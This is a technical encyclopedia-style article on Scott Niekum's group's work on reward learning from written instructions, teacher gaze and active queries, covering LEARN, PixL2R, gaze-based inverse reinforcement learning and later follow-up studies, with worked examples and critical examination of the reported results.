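# Scott Niekum's group on learning from language, gaze and active queries

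## The group, its aim and the basic ideas of reward learning

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or software agent infers what a person wants from evidence the person supplies, rather than from a goal written by a programmer. The usual evidence is a demonstration, which is a recording of a person doing the task or guiding the robot through it. Between 2018 and 2022, the computer scientist Scott Niekum and three of his doctoral students, all then at the University of Texas at Austin, looked for evidence that could supplement or replace demonstrations. Prasoon Goyal worked on written instructions, Akanksha Saran on the teacher's gaze, and Yuchen Cui on questions the learner chooses to ask.

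### The people

Niekum earned his doctorate in 2013 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst under Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. After two years at Carnegie Mellon University, he joined the faculty of the University of Texas at Austin in August 2015, where he ran the Personal Autonomous Robotics Lab (PeARL). He returned to UMass Amherst in September 2022 and, according to the university, is now a full professor and directs the Safe, Confident, and Aligned Learning + Robotics Lab (SCALAR).

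Niekum's curriculum vitae lists Cui and Saran as students from autumn 2015 to autumn 2021, and Goyal from spring 2017 to summer 2022. Raymond Mooney, who works on natural language processing, co-advised Goyal, and the roboticist Andrea Thomaz co-advised Saran. Saran wrote papers on gaze with Ruohan Zhang, also at Austin, and Elaine Short, who moved from Austin to Tufts University. The title of Cui's thesis, *Efficient Algorithms for Low-Effort Human Teaching of Robots*, would fit most of the three students' work.

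Cui also worked with a group at Carnegie Mellon on *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the ways people can teach machines. She and Pallavi Koppol contributed equally, and the other Carnegie Mellon authors were Henny Admoni, Reid Simmons, Aaron Steinfeld and Tesca Fitzgerald. Cui is now an assistant professor at the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab.

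The work on gaze and queries overlapped from early on. In *Scalable Robot Autonomy through Remote Operator Assistance and Lifelong Learning*, Niekum, Thomaz and colleagues presented gaze following and learning from critiques as parts of one project with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The US National Science Foundation funded the project with $486,276 from 2016 to 2019. Their example is a robot that sets out and clears a hotel breakfast. When something goes wrong and replanning does not help, the robot contacts a call centre, where a remote operator corrects it. The operator has little time for each robot, so the robot has to learn a lot from each answer.

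### What the lab set out to do

On his UMass Amherst home page, Niekum asked, "How can we ensure that inferred objectives are well-aligned with human desires?" He also asked how robots could draw on several kinds of cues, including natural language, gestures and gaze. He wanted robots to use active learning, in which the learner picks its own data, because people do not plan their demonstrations around what a particular robot is unsure of. Demonstrations are a good start, but they may leave out the cases the robot needs.

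The group also had a practical motive. In an interview with Hodges (2018), in *Professor Scott Niekum Teaches Robots to Help Humans with Dreaded Tasks*, Niekum said that an expert needs weeks or months to program a robot for one task in one environment, and that this will never scale to widespread use. He hoped that users would teach their robots themselves. He also said that gaze is hard to track from video and that language is "notoriously difficult to interpret correctly". The lab therefore wanted methods that could benefit from a cue even when the robot might have misread it. In the designs that followed, an instruction or a glance influences what the robot learns but does not fully determine it.

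### States, rewards and policies

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, ran their experiments in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders and jumps over skulls. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the picture on the screen. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as a jump or a step to the left. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total of these numbers over time. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The states, the actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward together form a *Markov decision process*.

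Later rewards count for less than early ones. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps is worth about 0.73 now. Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, write the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

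$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

The value of a single action, which the field calls its Q-value, is the reward of the present state plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\, E\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q-value.

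*Reinforcement learning* means learning a policy by trial and error from reward. It works badly when reward is rare. If a game gives 1 point at the end of a long path and nothing anywhere else, an agent that starts with random moves may wander for a very long time before it gets any signal. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards for progress and can speed up learning considerably, but Goyal and his co-authors point out that such rewards are hard to design, especially for non-experts.

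### Two ways to use a demonstration

Learning from demonstrations avoids the need to write a reward by hand. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This is supervised learning, the same kind of training that teaches a program to label photographs, and it needs neither a reward function nor trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and the agent then uses reinforcement learning to find a good policy for that reward.

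Saran, Short and colleagues (2020) explain in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* why a compact reward function typically carries over better to new situations than a cloned policy. The cloned policy contains no explicit model of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, whereas the reward function is meant to capture that goal. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a cup around a chair to a table, and someone then moves the chair. The cloned policy can only copy the old turns. A reward function that scores arrival at the table and penalises collisions still applies, so the robot can use it to work out a new path.

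The drawback is the computation needed to test each candidate reward, since the learner has to work out how a sensible person would act under it. There is also a problem in principle that more computing power does not solve.

### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in all the cases they studied. The extreme example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good, so whatever the person did was optimal.

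The zero reward is easy to rule out by hand, but other plausible rewards remain. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small world in which the expert keeps returning to one state. From there, the expert's preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. This behaviour fits a reward at any of the three states, since the expert may value the first state itself, or may value one of the other two and return to the first for another chance of reaching it.

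Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the optimal policy, so a robot that has the scale wrong still acts correctly. Ambiguity does harm when two candidate rewards are the same for everything in the demonstration but differ on something the robot will meet later. Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) set up an example in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*. They asked people to place a ladle either to the right of a yellow bowl or to the left of a red plate. The bowl and plate stood next to each other with a gap between them, so both instructions put the ladle in roughly the same spot. A robot that records only where the ladle ended up cannot tell which instruction the person was following. This makes no difference while the bowl and plate stay where they are, but if someone moves the plate, the two instructions put the ladle in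 different places.

More demonstrations of the same sort would not show which reward is correct. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) start from the known result that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They then show that, for a class of problems in which the agent also gains from varying its choices, demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can identify it. In the ladle case, changing the environment would mean moving the plate and asking for another demonstration. The extra evidence has to distinguish between the candidate rewards, and Niekum's students looked for such evidence in other places.

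### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

If the evidence fits more than one reward function, a learner can keep several as candidates. Ng and Russell had proposed rules of thumb for picking one. Ramachandran and Amir instead gave each candidate a probability and updated it as evidence came in. Saran's work on gaze and Cui's on queries both build on their method.

The update is Bayes' rule. Write $D$ for the demonstrations, as a list of states and the actions that the person took in them, and $R$ for a candidate reward function. Then

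$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The prior $P(R)$ is the learner's belief before any evidence. It can be uniform, or it can encode a guess about the task, for instance that only a few goal states matter much. The likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ is the probability that a person who wanted $R$ would have acted as this person did. The posterior $P(R \mid D)$ is the updated belief given that evidence.

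The likelihood requires a model of how people act. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise reward and follows a fixed policy, so that once $R$ is given each recorded action counts as a separate piece of evidence and the probabilities multiply. They also assume that the person picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value under $R$ if the person acts optimally from then on:

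$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\alpha Q^{*}(s,b,R)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions $b$ available in that state and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\alpha$ represents confidence in the demonstrator. At $\alpha = 0$, the person chooses at random and the demonstration carries no information. As $\alpha$ grows, the modeled person comes close to never making a mistake. In between, the person usually chooses well and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

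In a small example of the rule, the learner thinks two candidate rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, are equally likely, and the person can go left or right. Under $R_1$, going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0; under $R_2$, the values are swapped. The value of $\alpha$ is 2, and the learner sees the person go left once.

- If the person wants $R_1$, the probability of going left is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{0}) = 7.39/8.39$, or about 0.88.
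- If the person wants $R_2$, it is $e^{0}/(e^{2}+e^{0}) = 1/8.39$, or about 0.12.
- The prior gives both rewards the same weight, so it cancels, and the belief moves from 50/50 to about 88/12 in favour of $R_1$.

A second step to the left would bring the belief to about 98/2, while a step to the right would return it to 50/50. The size of each update depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the first observation would have moved the belief only to 62/38, and with $\alpha = 5$ to more than 99 per cent.

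In the ladle example, by contrast, both candidate rewards, "right of the bowl" and "left of the plate", assign a high value to the gap between the two objects. The person's action is about equally probable under either reward, so the likelihoods cancel and the belief stays at 50/50, even after a hundred demonstrations. The Bayesian method doesn't remove the ambiguity but does record it, which gives the learner something definite to ask about. A learner that commits to a single best guess has no such record.

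With a realistic number of states, there are too many reward functions to list, so the method samples them. It starts from a random reward function, changes it slightly, and compares the posterior probability of the new version with that of the old. It always accepts an improvement, and accepts a worse version with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old. Because it needs only this ratio, it never has to compute the normalizing constant in Bayes' rule. Over many steps, the accepted versions approximate the posterior.

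The learner must still act on its belief. Ramachandran and Amir evaluate the learner by *policy loss*, which is how much less value its policy achieves under the true reward than the best policy does. They prove that the policy that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the reward functions has the lowest expected loss. If the task in the example ended after a single choice, going left would have an expected loss of 0.12 and going right 0.88.

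The main weakness is that the model of the person allows for random mistakes but not for consistent misunderstanding. If someone misreads the robot's controls and makes the same mistake ten times, the formula treats this as ten independent pieces of evidence for the wrong reward, and the learner assigns that reward a high probability. Someone also has to assume a value for $\alpha$, which has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving $\alpha$ gives exactly the same probabilities.

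Goyal addressed limited evidence by letting the person say more, and he tested this with training runs in simulators. Saran had the learner learn from where the teacher looks. She measured the eye movements of people teaching a robot, then trained game-playing agents with gaze data. Cui let the learner ask questions and tested her methods with simulated teachers, which are programs that answer in place of a person. She and her co-authors later surveyed the literature on other ways of teaching.

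## Written instructions as reward: the LEARN and PixL2R experiments

Goyal's first system, LEARN (the LanguagE-Action Reward Network), gives a game-playing agent extra reward when its moves match a written instruction, such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left". These intermediate rewards are a form of reward shaping and add to the 1 point the agent earns from the game for reaching the goal.

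### How LEARN turns a sentence into reward

LEARN first needs examples of how people describe play. Goyal and colleagues cut 20 recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge into 2,708 three-second clips. For each clip, they paid three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write what they would tell a friend who wanted to play the same way. After removing sets of answers with generic remarks such as "Good game!", the researchers had 6,870 descriptions, some of them misspelled ("climbling down the ladder") and some nearly useless ("wait").

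LEARN summarises a stretch of play using only the player's actions, not the picture on the screen. The summary is an *action-frequency vector*, a list of 18 numbers, each giving the share of time steps on which the player took one of the game's 18 actions. If a player goes left in six of ten steps, jumps left in three and does nothing in one, the vector holds 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for those actions and 0 for the rest.

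The researchers then paired vectors with sentences. A pair was related if the sentence described the clip the vector came from, and unrelated if the sentence described another clip or the vector was random. They trained a neural network on 160,000 of these pairs to output the probabilities that a pair was related or unrelated. The training pairs came from 14 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level, and they kept the other ten rooms for validation and testing.

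When the agent plays, LEARN computes the vector $f_t$ for all its moves so far and compares it with the instruction. The difference between the two probabilities is the *potential*, which lies between −1 and 1:

$$\phi(f_t) = p_{\text{related}}(f_t) - p_{\text{unrelated}}(f_t)$$

The extra reward depends on how the potential changes from one step to the next:

$$R_{\text{lang}}(f_t) = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1})$$

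Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the agent's move raises the potential from 0.2 to 0.4. The extra reward is 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.196. If the agent then strays from the instruction and the potential falls back to 0.2, the extra reward is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.202. The agent loses slightly more than it gained, so it can't gain extra reward by going back and forth.

### Why the best policy stays the same

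Rewards of this form are called *potential-based*. Over a run of $T$ steps, each potential except the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, and the discounted total shrinks to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\,\phi(f_t)-\phi(f_{t-1})\right] = \gamma^{T}\phi(f_T)-\phi(f_0)$$

The starting potential $\phi(f_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, and $\gamma^{T}\phi(f_T)$ goes to zero as the run gets longer. This means every policy gets the same total from the language reward, so the policy that was best without it is still best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999 for potentials that depend only on the current state.

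LEARN's potential depends on past actions, so Goyal and colleagues define a larger problem whose states also include counts of the actions taken so far. The counts do not affect the game or its reward, so a policy that is optimal in the original problem is also optimal in the larger one. The potential is now a function of the state, so the 1999 result applies. The LEARN proof does not treat the end of an episode separately. If an episode stops after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^{T}\phi(f_T)$ remains in the return unless the programmer sets the final potential to zero.

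Under this guarantee, an instruction can help the agent find the goal, but the point from the game still determines which goal is worth reaching. LEARN therefore uses language to guide exploration and doesn't infer a person's wishes the way inverse reinforcement learning does.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns. If the network wrongly treats running right as a match for "climb down the ladder", the agent gets reward for running right immediately. The losses that balance it come later, either at 0.004 a step while the potential stays at 0.4 or all at once when the agent changes course. With unlimited practice, the agent would learn that running right gains it nothing overall, but if it has only 500,000 steps, it may spend most of them running right.

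### The test in Montezuma's Revenge

Goyal and colleagues defined 15 tasks, each with a fixed start and goal, and collected three descriptions of each from Mechanical Turk workers. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 500,000 steps per run. They did 10 runs with each description and another 10 per task without language. To avoid tuning on the test task, they chose the weight of the language reward and the type of text encoder for each task using results from the other 14.

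On average, the agents with language completed the task 1,529 times during training and the agents without it 903 times. That is a gain of 69 per cent, although the abstract's figure is 60. The agents with language reached 903 successes after about 358,000 steps, 28 per cent sooner than the agents without it.

Learning with language was significantly faster on 11 tasks, slower on one, and not significantly different on three. After training, the researchers ran the final policies for another 10,000 steps. The policies trained with language did significantly better on eight tasks, with no significant difference on the other seven.

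The task on which language slowed learning involved jumping and climbing down a rope. One worker had written "go down the rope and to the bottom", but the language reward correlated more strongly with moves to the right (0.56) and left (0.54) than with moves down (0.33). Goyal and colleagues found that LEARN was generally unreliable on descriptions with the word "jump". They suggest that players usually jump while moving left or right, and that people use much the same words for jumping on the spot, to the left and to the right, which makes it hard for the network to learn which of the three actions the word refers to.

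Other errors follow from the action-frequency vector. "Jump, then go down" and "go down, then jump" can produce the same vector, so LEARN can't reward the right order. It also can't connect "ladder" or "skull" to anything on the screen. The researchers think it worked anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction, so "down" usually implies the ladder. In the ladle example, where the instruction could be "right of the bowl" or "left of the plate", LEARN couldn't use the words that identify the location.

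The researchers also added random noise to the potential on one task, and the language reward still helped even when the noise was large. But random noise averages out over many steps, so this test doesn't cover a network that consistently misinterprets "jump".

### PixL2R: from moves to video

*PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) replaced the list of moves with video. The experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, turns taps and opens windows. Each action is a set of continuous numbers for the arm's movement and grip, so there is no short list of actions to count. PixL2R takes frames from three cameras and a description such as "Push the green button", and outputs a score from −1 to 1.

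The training target depends on how much of the task the video shows. For a matching description, the target is 0.5 for half of a video and 1 for the whole video. For a description that doesn't match, the targets are −0.5 and −1. When a scene held several objects, the researchers took the wrong description from a task with one of the other objects in view. Otherwise the network could have done well by checking only whether the described object was present, without learning whether the robot was using it. The network's score then serves as the potential in the same formula as before.

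The test started with 39 scenarios, three for each of 13 tasks. The researchers first trained agents on each scenario with a reward only for success, and then with the rewards Meta-World's designers had written by hand. They kept the 16 scenarios in which the hand-designed rewards led to significantly more successes. They reasoned that the other 23 were either easy enough to learn without those rewards or too hard to learn in 500,000 steps even with them.

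On those 16 scenarios, adding the language reward to the hand-designed reward raised the average number of successes from 79.4 to 126.9, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.034). Language also helped when the only other reward was for success (p = 0.007). These results hold for tasks of middling difficulty, and an average over all 39 scenarios might be quite different. The selection may also have exaggerated the benefit in the success-only comparison. If the researchers chose the scenarios using the same success-only runs that served as the baseline, they would have favoured scenarios where those runs happened to go badly. The same bias would work against language in the comparison with hand-designed rewards, which makes the rise to 126.9 more convincing.

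Two simpler versions of PixL2R had higher averages than the full model:

| Reward | Average successes | p-value against hand-designed reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed only | 79.4 | – |
| With full PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| With last video frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| With word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| With one camera | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| With frame order ignored | 78.4 | 0.96 |

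Goyal and colleagues did not report a statistical test comparing the simpler versions with the full one, so the simpler versions' higher averages may be due to chance. Still, the table shows no benefit from reading the words in order. The descriptions were short, and a few words such as "green" and "button" were enough to identify the task. Most descriptions mentioned only the object the robot handled. PixL2R connects words to objects, which LEARN could not do, but the experiment hardly tests relations between objects, such as "right of the bowl".

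### When the language reward is wrong

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argued that earlier successes with language rewards were due in large part to weak baselines. PPO explores poorly on its own, so they compared it with PPO plus random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching states it hasn't seen before. They used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, each with several instructions in sequence, and trained a new language classifier on the clips that Goyal's group had collected.

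PPO alone never solved any of the rooms. With the curiosity bonus, it solved them in every run. When the researchers added the language reward to the curiosity bonus, the success rate fell to 16.7 per cent. LEARN's baseline was PPO without a curiosity bonus, so the gain of 69 per cent shows that instructions help an agent that explores poorly, but not that they help one that already explores well.

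To find the cause, Huang and his co-authors replaced the classifier with programs that could read the game's internal state. All runs succeeded with a program that rewarded only complete matches in the right order. A program that also gave half the reward for partial matches cut the success rate to 73.3 per cent. One that ignored the order of the instructions cut it to 16.7 per cent, because agents kept following the last instruction, to walk to the exit door, without first fetching the key. LEARN also ignores order, although its tasks had only one instruction each.

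However, the experiment tests LEARN only indirectly, because it used a different classifier and longer tasks, and its settings clip the language reward to between 0 and 1. In the worked example above, clipping would let an agent gain 0.196 when the potential rose and lose nothing when it fell, so it could accumulate reward by going back and forth. Clipping therefore removes the protection that potential-based rewards provide. Huang and colleagues also say that language helped in the easiest room, but their figures clearly support this only for the program that rewarded complete matches. With the trained classifier, 40 per cent of runs succeeded there, compared with 100 per cent with curiosity alone.

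A second paper from the same group, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared the effects of two kinds of reward error. A *false positive* is reward for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and a *false negative* is missing reward for behaviour that does. The researchers gave some agents correct rewards plus small mistaken ones at extra places on the map, and removed some of the correct rewards for others. The mistaken rewards hurt learning more. This makes sense, since an agent that misses one reward can still find the next, while one rewarded in the wrong place has a reason to stay there. When trained models supplied the rewards, agents in Montezuma's Revenge even received reward for falling off cliffs.

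The paper reports that a system it calls Pixl2R scored below a curiosity-driven agent in all three games. Unlike Goyal's original, this system uses a single frame. It also rewards the agent at every step for the similarity itself, up to a cap, whereas the original rewarded changes in similarity. An agent can therefore collect reward by staying where similarity is high. The result is good evidence against rewarding raw similarity but much weaker evidence against PixL2R.

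Huang and colleagues propose rewarding the agent only once for each instruction, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and giving smaller rewards for instructions that seem to be fulfilled all the time. Combined with a curiosity bonus, this raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.267, against 0.174 for curiosity alone. But an instruction can slow an agent down even when the reward model interprets it correctly. In Crafter, a survival game, the combination scored 11.0, against 19.7 for curiosity alone, and the researchers blame the fixed list of instructions, which didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

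### Later ways to use language

Niekum has since worked on a method that turns a sentence into a policy without training for each new task. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts with an agent that has already learned a wide range of behaviours from millions of unlabelled recorded steps. A video model turns the sentence into a short clip of what the behaviour might look like. The system matches each frame to the most similar moment in the agent's recorded experience. It then averages the features of those moments and uses the average to select a policy that visits similar states.

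The researchers tried 25 instructions, such as "do lunges" and "cartwheel", on four simulated bodies. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, compared videos of each result with those of a simpler baseline and chose RLZero in 83.2 per cent of cases. The best competing method won 76.8 per cent against the same baseline. With 125 comparisons for each method, the gap is only eight wins, and GPT-4o was used in place of human judges. The difference in speed is much clearer, since RLZero took about 25 seconds for each instruction, while the competing method needed three to five hours of training.

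RLZero does not need thousands of descriptions of play in the same game, as LEARN does, and its agent does not explore with a language reward that might mislead it. Misreadings still happen, but in different ways. The video model may fail to produce the requested behaviour, or the matching step may confuse a figure's head with its legs. A person can at least watch the generated video to see what went wrong.

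People can also use language to tell a robot which way of doing a task they prefer. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a person one robot movement and let them reply with a correction such as "move farther from the stove". Their system represents movements and sentences as vectors in the same space. It learns from examples that the vector for this sentence should point from the original movement towards one that is farther from the stove. The system treats this correction as a preference for the improved movement over the original, and as weaker evidence that the person cared more about the stove than about anything else they could have mentioned.

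Unlike in LEARN, the sentences here change the learned reward function itself, and with it the best policy. In studies with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, people rated the results 23.9 per cent higher on average than those of a method that asked them to choose between two movements. Teaching was also 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. Each study had only 10 participants, and the same 10 people took part in the first two.

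Other groups have kept the idea of scoring video against text but built on existing models trained on large collections of images and text. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to estimate how much of a task a video has completed. The examples show only successes, so the researchers create failures by running videos backwards from some point. A robot that has just grasped a cup then seems to drop it, and the target score falls. The model processes the frames as a sequence, so it can distinguish pushing from pulling, and the researchers reword each instruction several ways to make it less sensitive to phrasing. The method performed twice as well as its competitors in simulation and improved an already trained two-armed robot's performance on new tasks fivefold. It still needed about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 other tasks in the same setting, and a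 person to confirm each success.

Unlike LEARN, these models take account of objects and, to a large extent, the order of events, but false positives are harder to eliminate. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take in both images and text, on 2,831 videos of real robots and found none reliable across all tasks. In simulation, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers then trained two models of their own on successful videos paired with instructions that the robot had not followed, much as Goyal had paired videos with the wrong object. These models ranked first and fourth among the 22, and on a real robot the larger one closed much of the gap to rewards given by people.

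*VLAW* (2026) reports a simpler remedy. When asked whether a robot had succeeded, a vision-language model answered "yes" too often. Counting a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives in 40 hand-labelled videos. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, but if Huang's results carry over to robots, those errors do less harm than false positives.

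## Where teachers look: a study of people and a test in Atari games

Writing an instruction takes extra effort, but people look at things anyway while they demonstrate a task.

### What people looked at

Saran and colleagues recruited 20 people, half of whom had never operated a robot arm, and gave them eye-tracking glasses. In one task, they poured pasta from a green cup into a red bowl and from a yellow cup into a blue one. The other task was the ladle task, in which two instructions lead to the same spot. Everyone gave demonstrations with their own hands while the robot watched, and also by physically guiding the robot's arm. Because of calibration problems and lost data, only 16 people's recordings were usable for each task.

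The researchers counted a look as a *fixation* if it stayed on one object for more than 100 milliseconds. People fixated far more on objects that mattered to the task than on anything else. When they poured with their own hands, their fixations matched the target of the current step at least 75 per cent of the time for experienced robot users and 70 per cent for newcomers.

Gaze also differed between the two ladle instructions. People told to place the ladle left of the plate looked longer at the plate, and those told to place it right of the bowl looked longer at the bowl. The researchers report a statistically significant difference for people using their own hands and for newcomers guiding the arm, but not for experienced users guiding the arm.

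Gaze was much noisier when people guided the arm, because they kept glancing at the gripper. In the pouring task, the total number of gaze switches between objects was 12 times as high as when people used their own hands. Part of this difference is due to time, since the researchers had about 124 minutes of arm guidance and 27 minutes of people using their own hands across both tasks. If the ratio was similar for pouring alone, people switched their gaze two to three times as often per minute when guiding the arm.

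Gaze was less useful for recognising the steps of a task. Saran's team trained two neural networks to label each video frame with the current step, with and without the gaze coordinates. Gaze raised accuracy by 0.7 and 6.5 percentage points when people used their own hands, and by 0.8 and 1.1 points when they guided the arm. The "up to 6%" in the abstract refers to the largest of these four gains.

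### From fixation times to reward

The researchers then added gaze to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Each candidate reward function for the ladle task assigns weights to five positions on and around each object. Write $w_i$ for the total weight at object $i$ and $f_i$ for the time the teacher spent fixating on it. The gaze term is

$$P(R \mid G) = -\sum_{i,j} I_{ij}\,\frac{f_i}{f_j}$$

where $I_{ij}$ is 1 if the teacher looked longer at object $i$ than at object $j$ but the reward gives $i$ less weight, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher watched the plate for 6 seconds and the bowl for 2. A reward that weights the bowl more gets a penalty of 6/2 = 3, and one that weights the plate more gets none.

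The paper calls this term a prior, but it is never positive, so it can't be a probability. Multiplying it into Bayes' rule, as printed, would give a value of zero to exactly the rewards that agree with the gaze. It makes sense as a score added to the logarithm of the likelihood. Then a penalty of 3 makes a reward about 20 times less probable, and the belief that was stuck at 50/50 in the ladle example moves to about 95/5. The formula also needs a safeguard against dividing by zero when the teacher never looks at an object.

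The researchers used five ambiguous demonstrations and measured policy loss over 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. When people demonstrated with their own hands, gaze cut the loss by 93 per cent (from 0.678 to 0.046) when the instruction referred to the bowl, and by 42 per cent (from 0.036 to 0.021) when it referred to the plate. The headline figure of 67.4 per cent is the mean of these two reductions. With arm guidance, the mean reduction was 53.7 per cent.

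Without gaze, the learner had more or less guessed the plate, so it did well when the instruction named the plate and badly when it named the bowl. With a single arm-guided demonstration, it favored the bowl instead, with a loss of 0.073 for the bowl and 0.666 for the plate. Gaze helped most where the guess was wrong. This is good evidence that gaze can resolve this ambiguity, but it comes from one simple task in which people had a reason to look at the object named in the instruction.

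### A gaze loss for game-playing agents

In the Atari work, Saran and Short, together with Ruohan Zhang and Niekum, used gaze to influence which parts of the screen a neural network responds to. Their method, *coverage-based gaze loss* (CGL), takes the activations of the network's last image-processing layer, which still form a rough map of the screen. It combines them into one map $f'$ whose cells add up to 1, and compares this with a map $g$ of human gaze that also adds up to 1:

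$$\mathrm{CGL}(g,f') = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\log\frac{g_{ij}+\epsilon}{f'_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The constant $\epsilon$, about $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, prevents division by zero. Training minimises $(1-\alpha)$ times the ordinary imitation loss plus $\alpha$ times the gaze loss. The trained agent plays without gaze data.

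Take a screen with four cells, where the person's gaze is split equally between cells 1 and 2:

- If the network's activation is split the same way, the loss is 0.
- If the network spreads its activation evenly over all four cells, the loss is 0.69.
- If it puts half on cell 1 and half on cell 3, and so misses cell 2, the loss is about 17.7.

Missing something the person looked at therefore carries a very large penalty. Activation in places the person ignored is also penalized, though indirectly and fairly mildly, because the cells of $f'$ add up to 1 and any activation in cells 3 and 4 leaves less for cells 1 and 2. This is why the even spread has a penalty of 0.69 even though it covers both gazed cells. Saran and Short write that activation in ignored places carries no penalty, which they wanted because players can keep an object in mind without looking at it.

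The gaze data came from Atari-HEAD, a public collection in which four people played 20 games. The game paused at every frame until the player acted, so players had time to look at everything important. A teacher playing at normal speed would probably give a poorer signal. The researchers trained a separate network to predict gaze and used its predicted maps, rather than the recorded gaze, for both CGL and the rival methods, because the rival methods needed gaze estimates during play.

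### The results in 20 games

The researchers added CGL to three learners: behavioural cloning, behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) and T-REX. BCO receives the screen images but not the player's actions, so it first experiments on its own to learn what each action does, then infers which actions the player took. T-REX, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, takes recordings ranked by game score and learns a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked recordings. An agent then trains on that reward.

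| Learner | Average gain with 15 minutes of play | Average gain with 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 95% (19 of 20 games better) | 86% (20 better) |
| BCO | 161% (14 better) | 344% (11 better) |
| T-REX | 390% (15 better; 30 minutes of play) | 374% (15 better) |

The headline gains of 95, 343 and 390 per cent each use the better result from the two data sizes. For BCO with 300 minutes of data, the text gives the number of improved games as 12, but the published scores show 11.

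A few games strongly affect these averages. With 15 minutes of play, behavioural cloning improved by 1,100 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge, from 100 points to 1,200, and by an average of 42 per cent in the other 19 games. The T-REX average has a standard error of 204 percentage points. Frostbite contributes most to that average, but its score rose only from 1 point to 37, while plain behavioural cloning scored over 1,600. The behavioural cloning results are the most convincing of the three because nearly every game improved.

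Saran and Short compared CGL with two earlier ways to use gaze. *Attention-guided imitation learning* (AGIL) adds a second channel that processes the image masked by the gaze map. With 300 minutes of data, AGIL improved on behavioural cloning by 52 per cent. But a network with the same extra channel and no gaze improved by 28 per cent, so about half of AGIL's gain may have come from its larger size. CGL improved on behavioural cloning by 86 per cent without enlarging the network.

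*Gaze-modulated dropout* randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but is less likely to do so near the person's gaze. With BCO and 300 minutes of data, it gained 212 per cent, compared with 344 per cent for CGL. When the researchers replaced the gaze maps in CGL with maps of what was moving on the screen, the gain was 213 per cent. They concluded that gaze contains useful information beyond motion.

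But that conclusion depends heavily on Centipede, where the score rose from 184 to 8,391 with gaze and to 3,668 with motion. In the other 15 games with all three percentages, the average gains were 115 per cent for both CGL and motion and 113 per cent for dropout. Some of the agents also seem to have barely played. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, all three versions scored exactly 210 in every episode. The BCO results are therefore weak evidence on whether gaze is better than motion.

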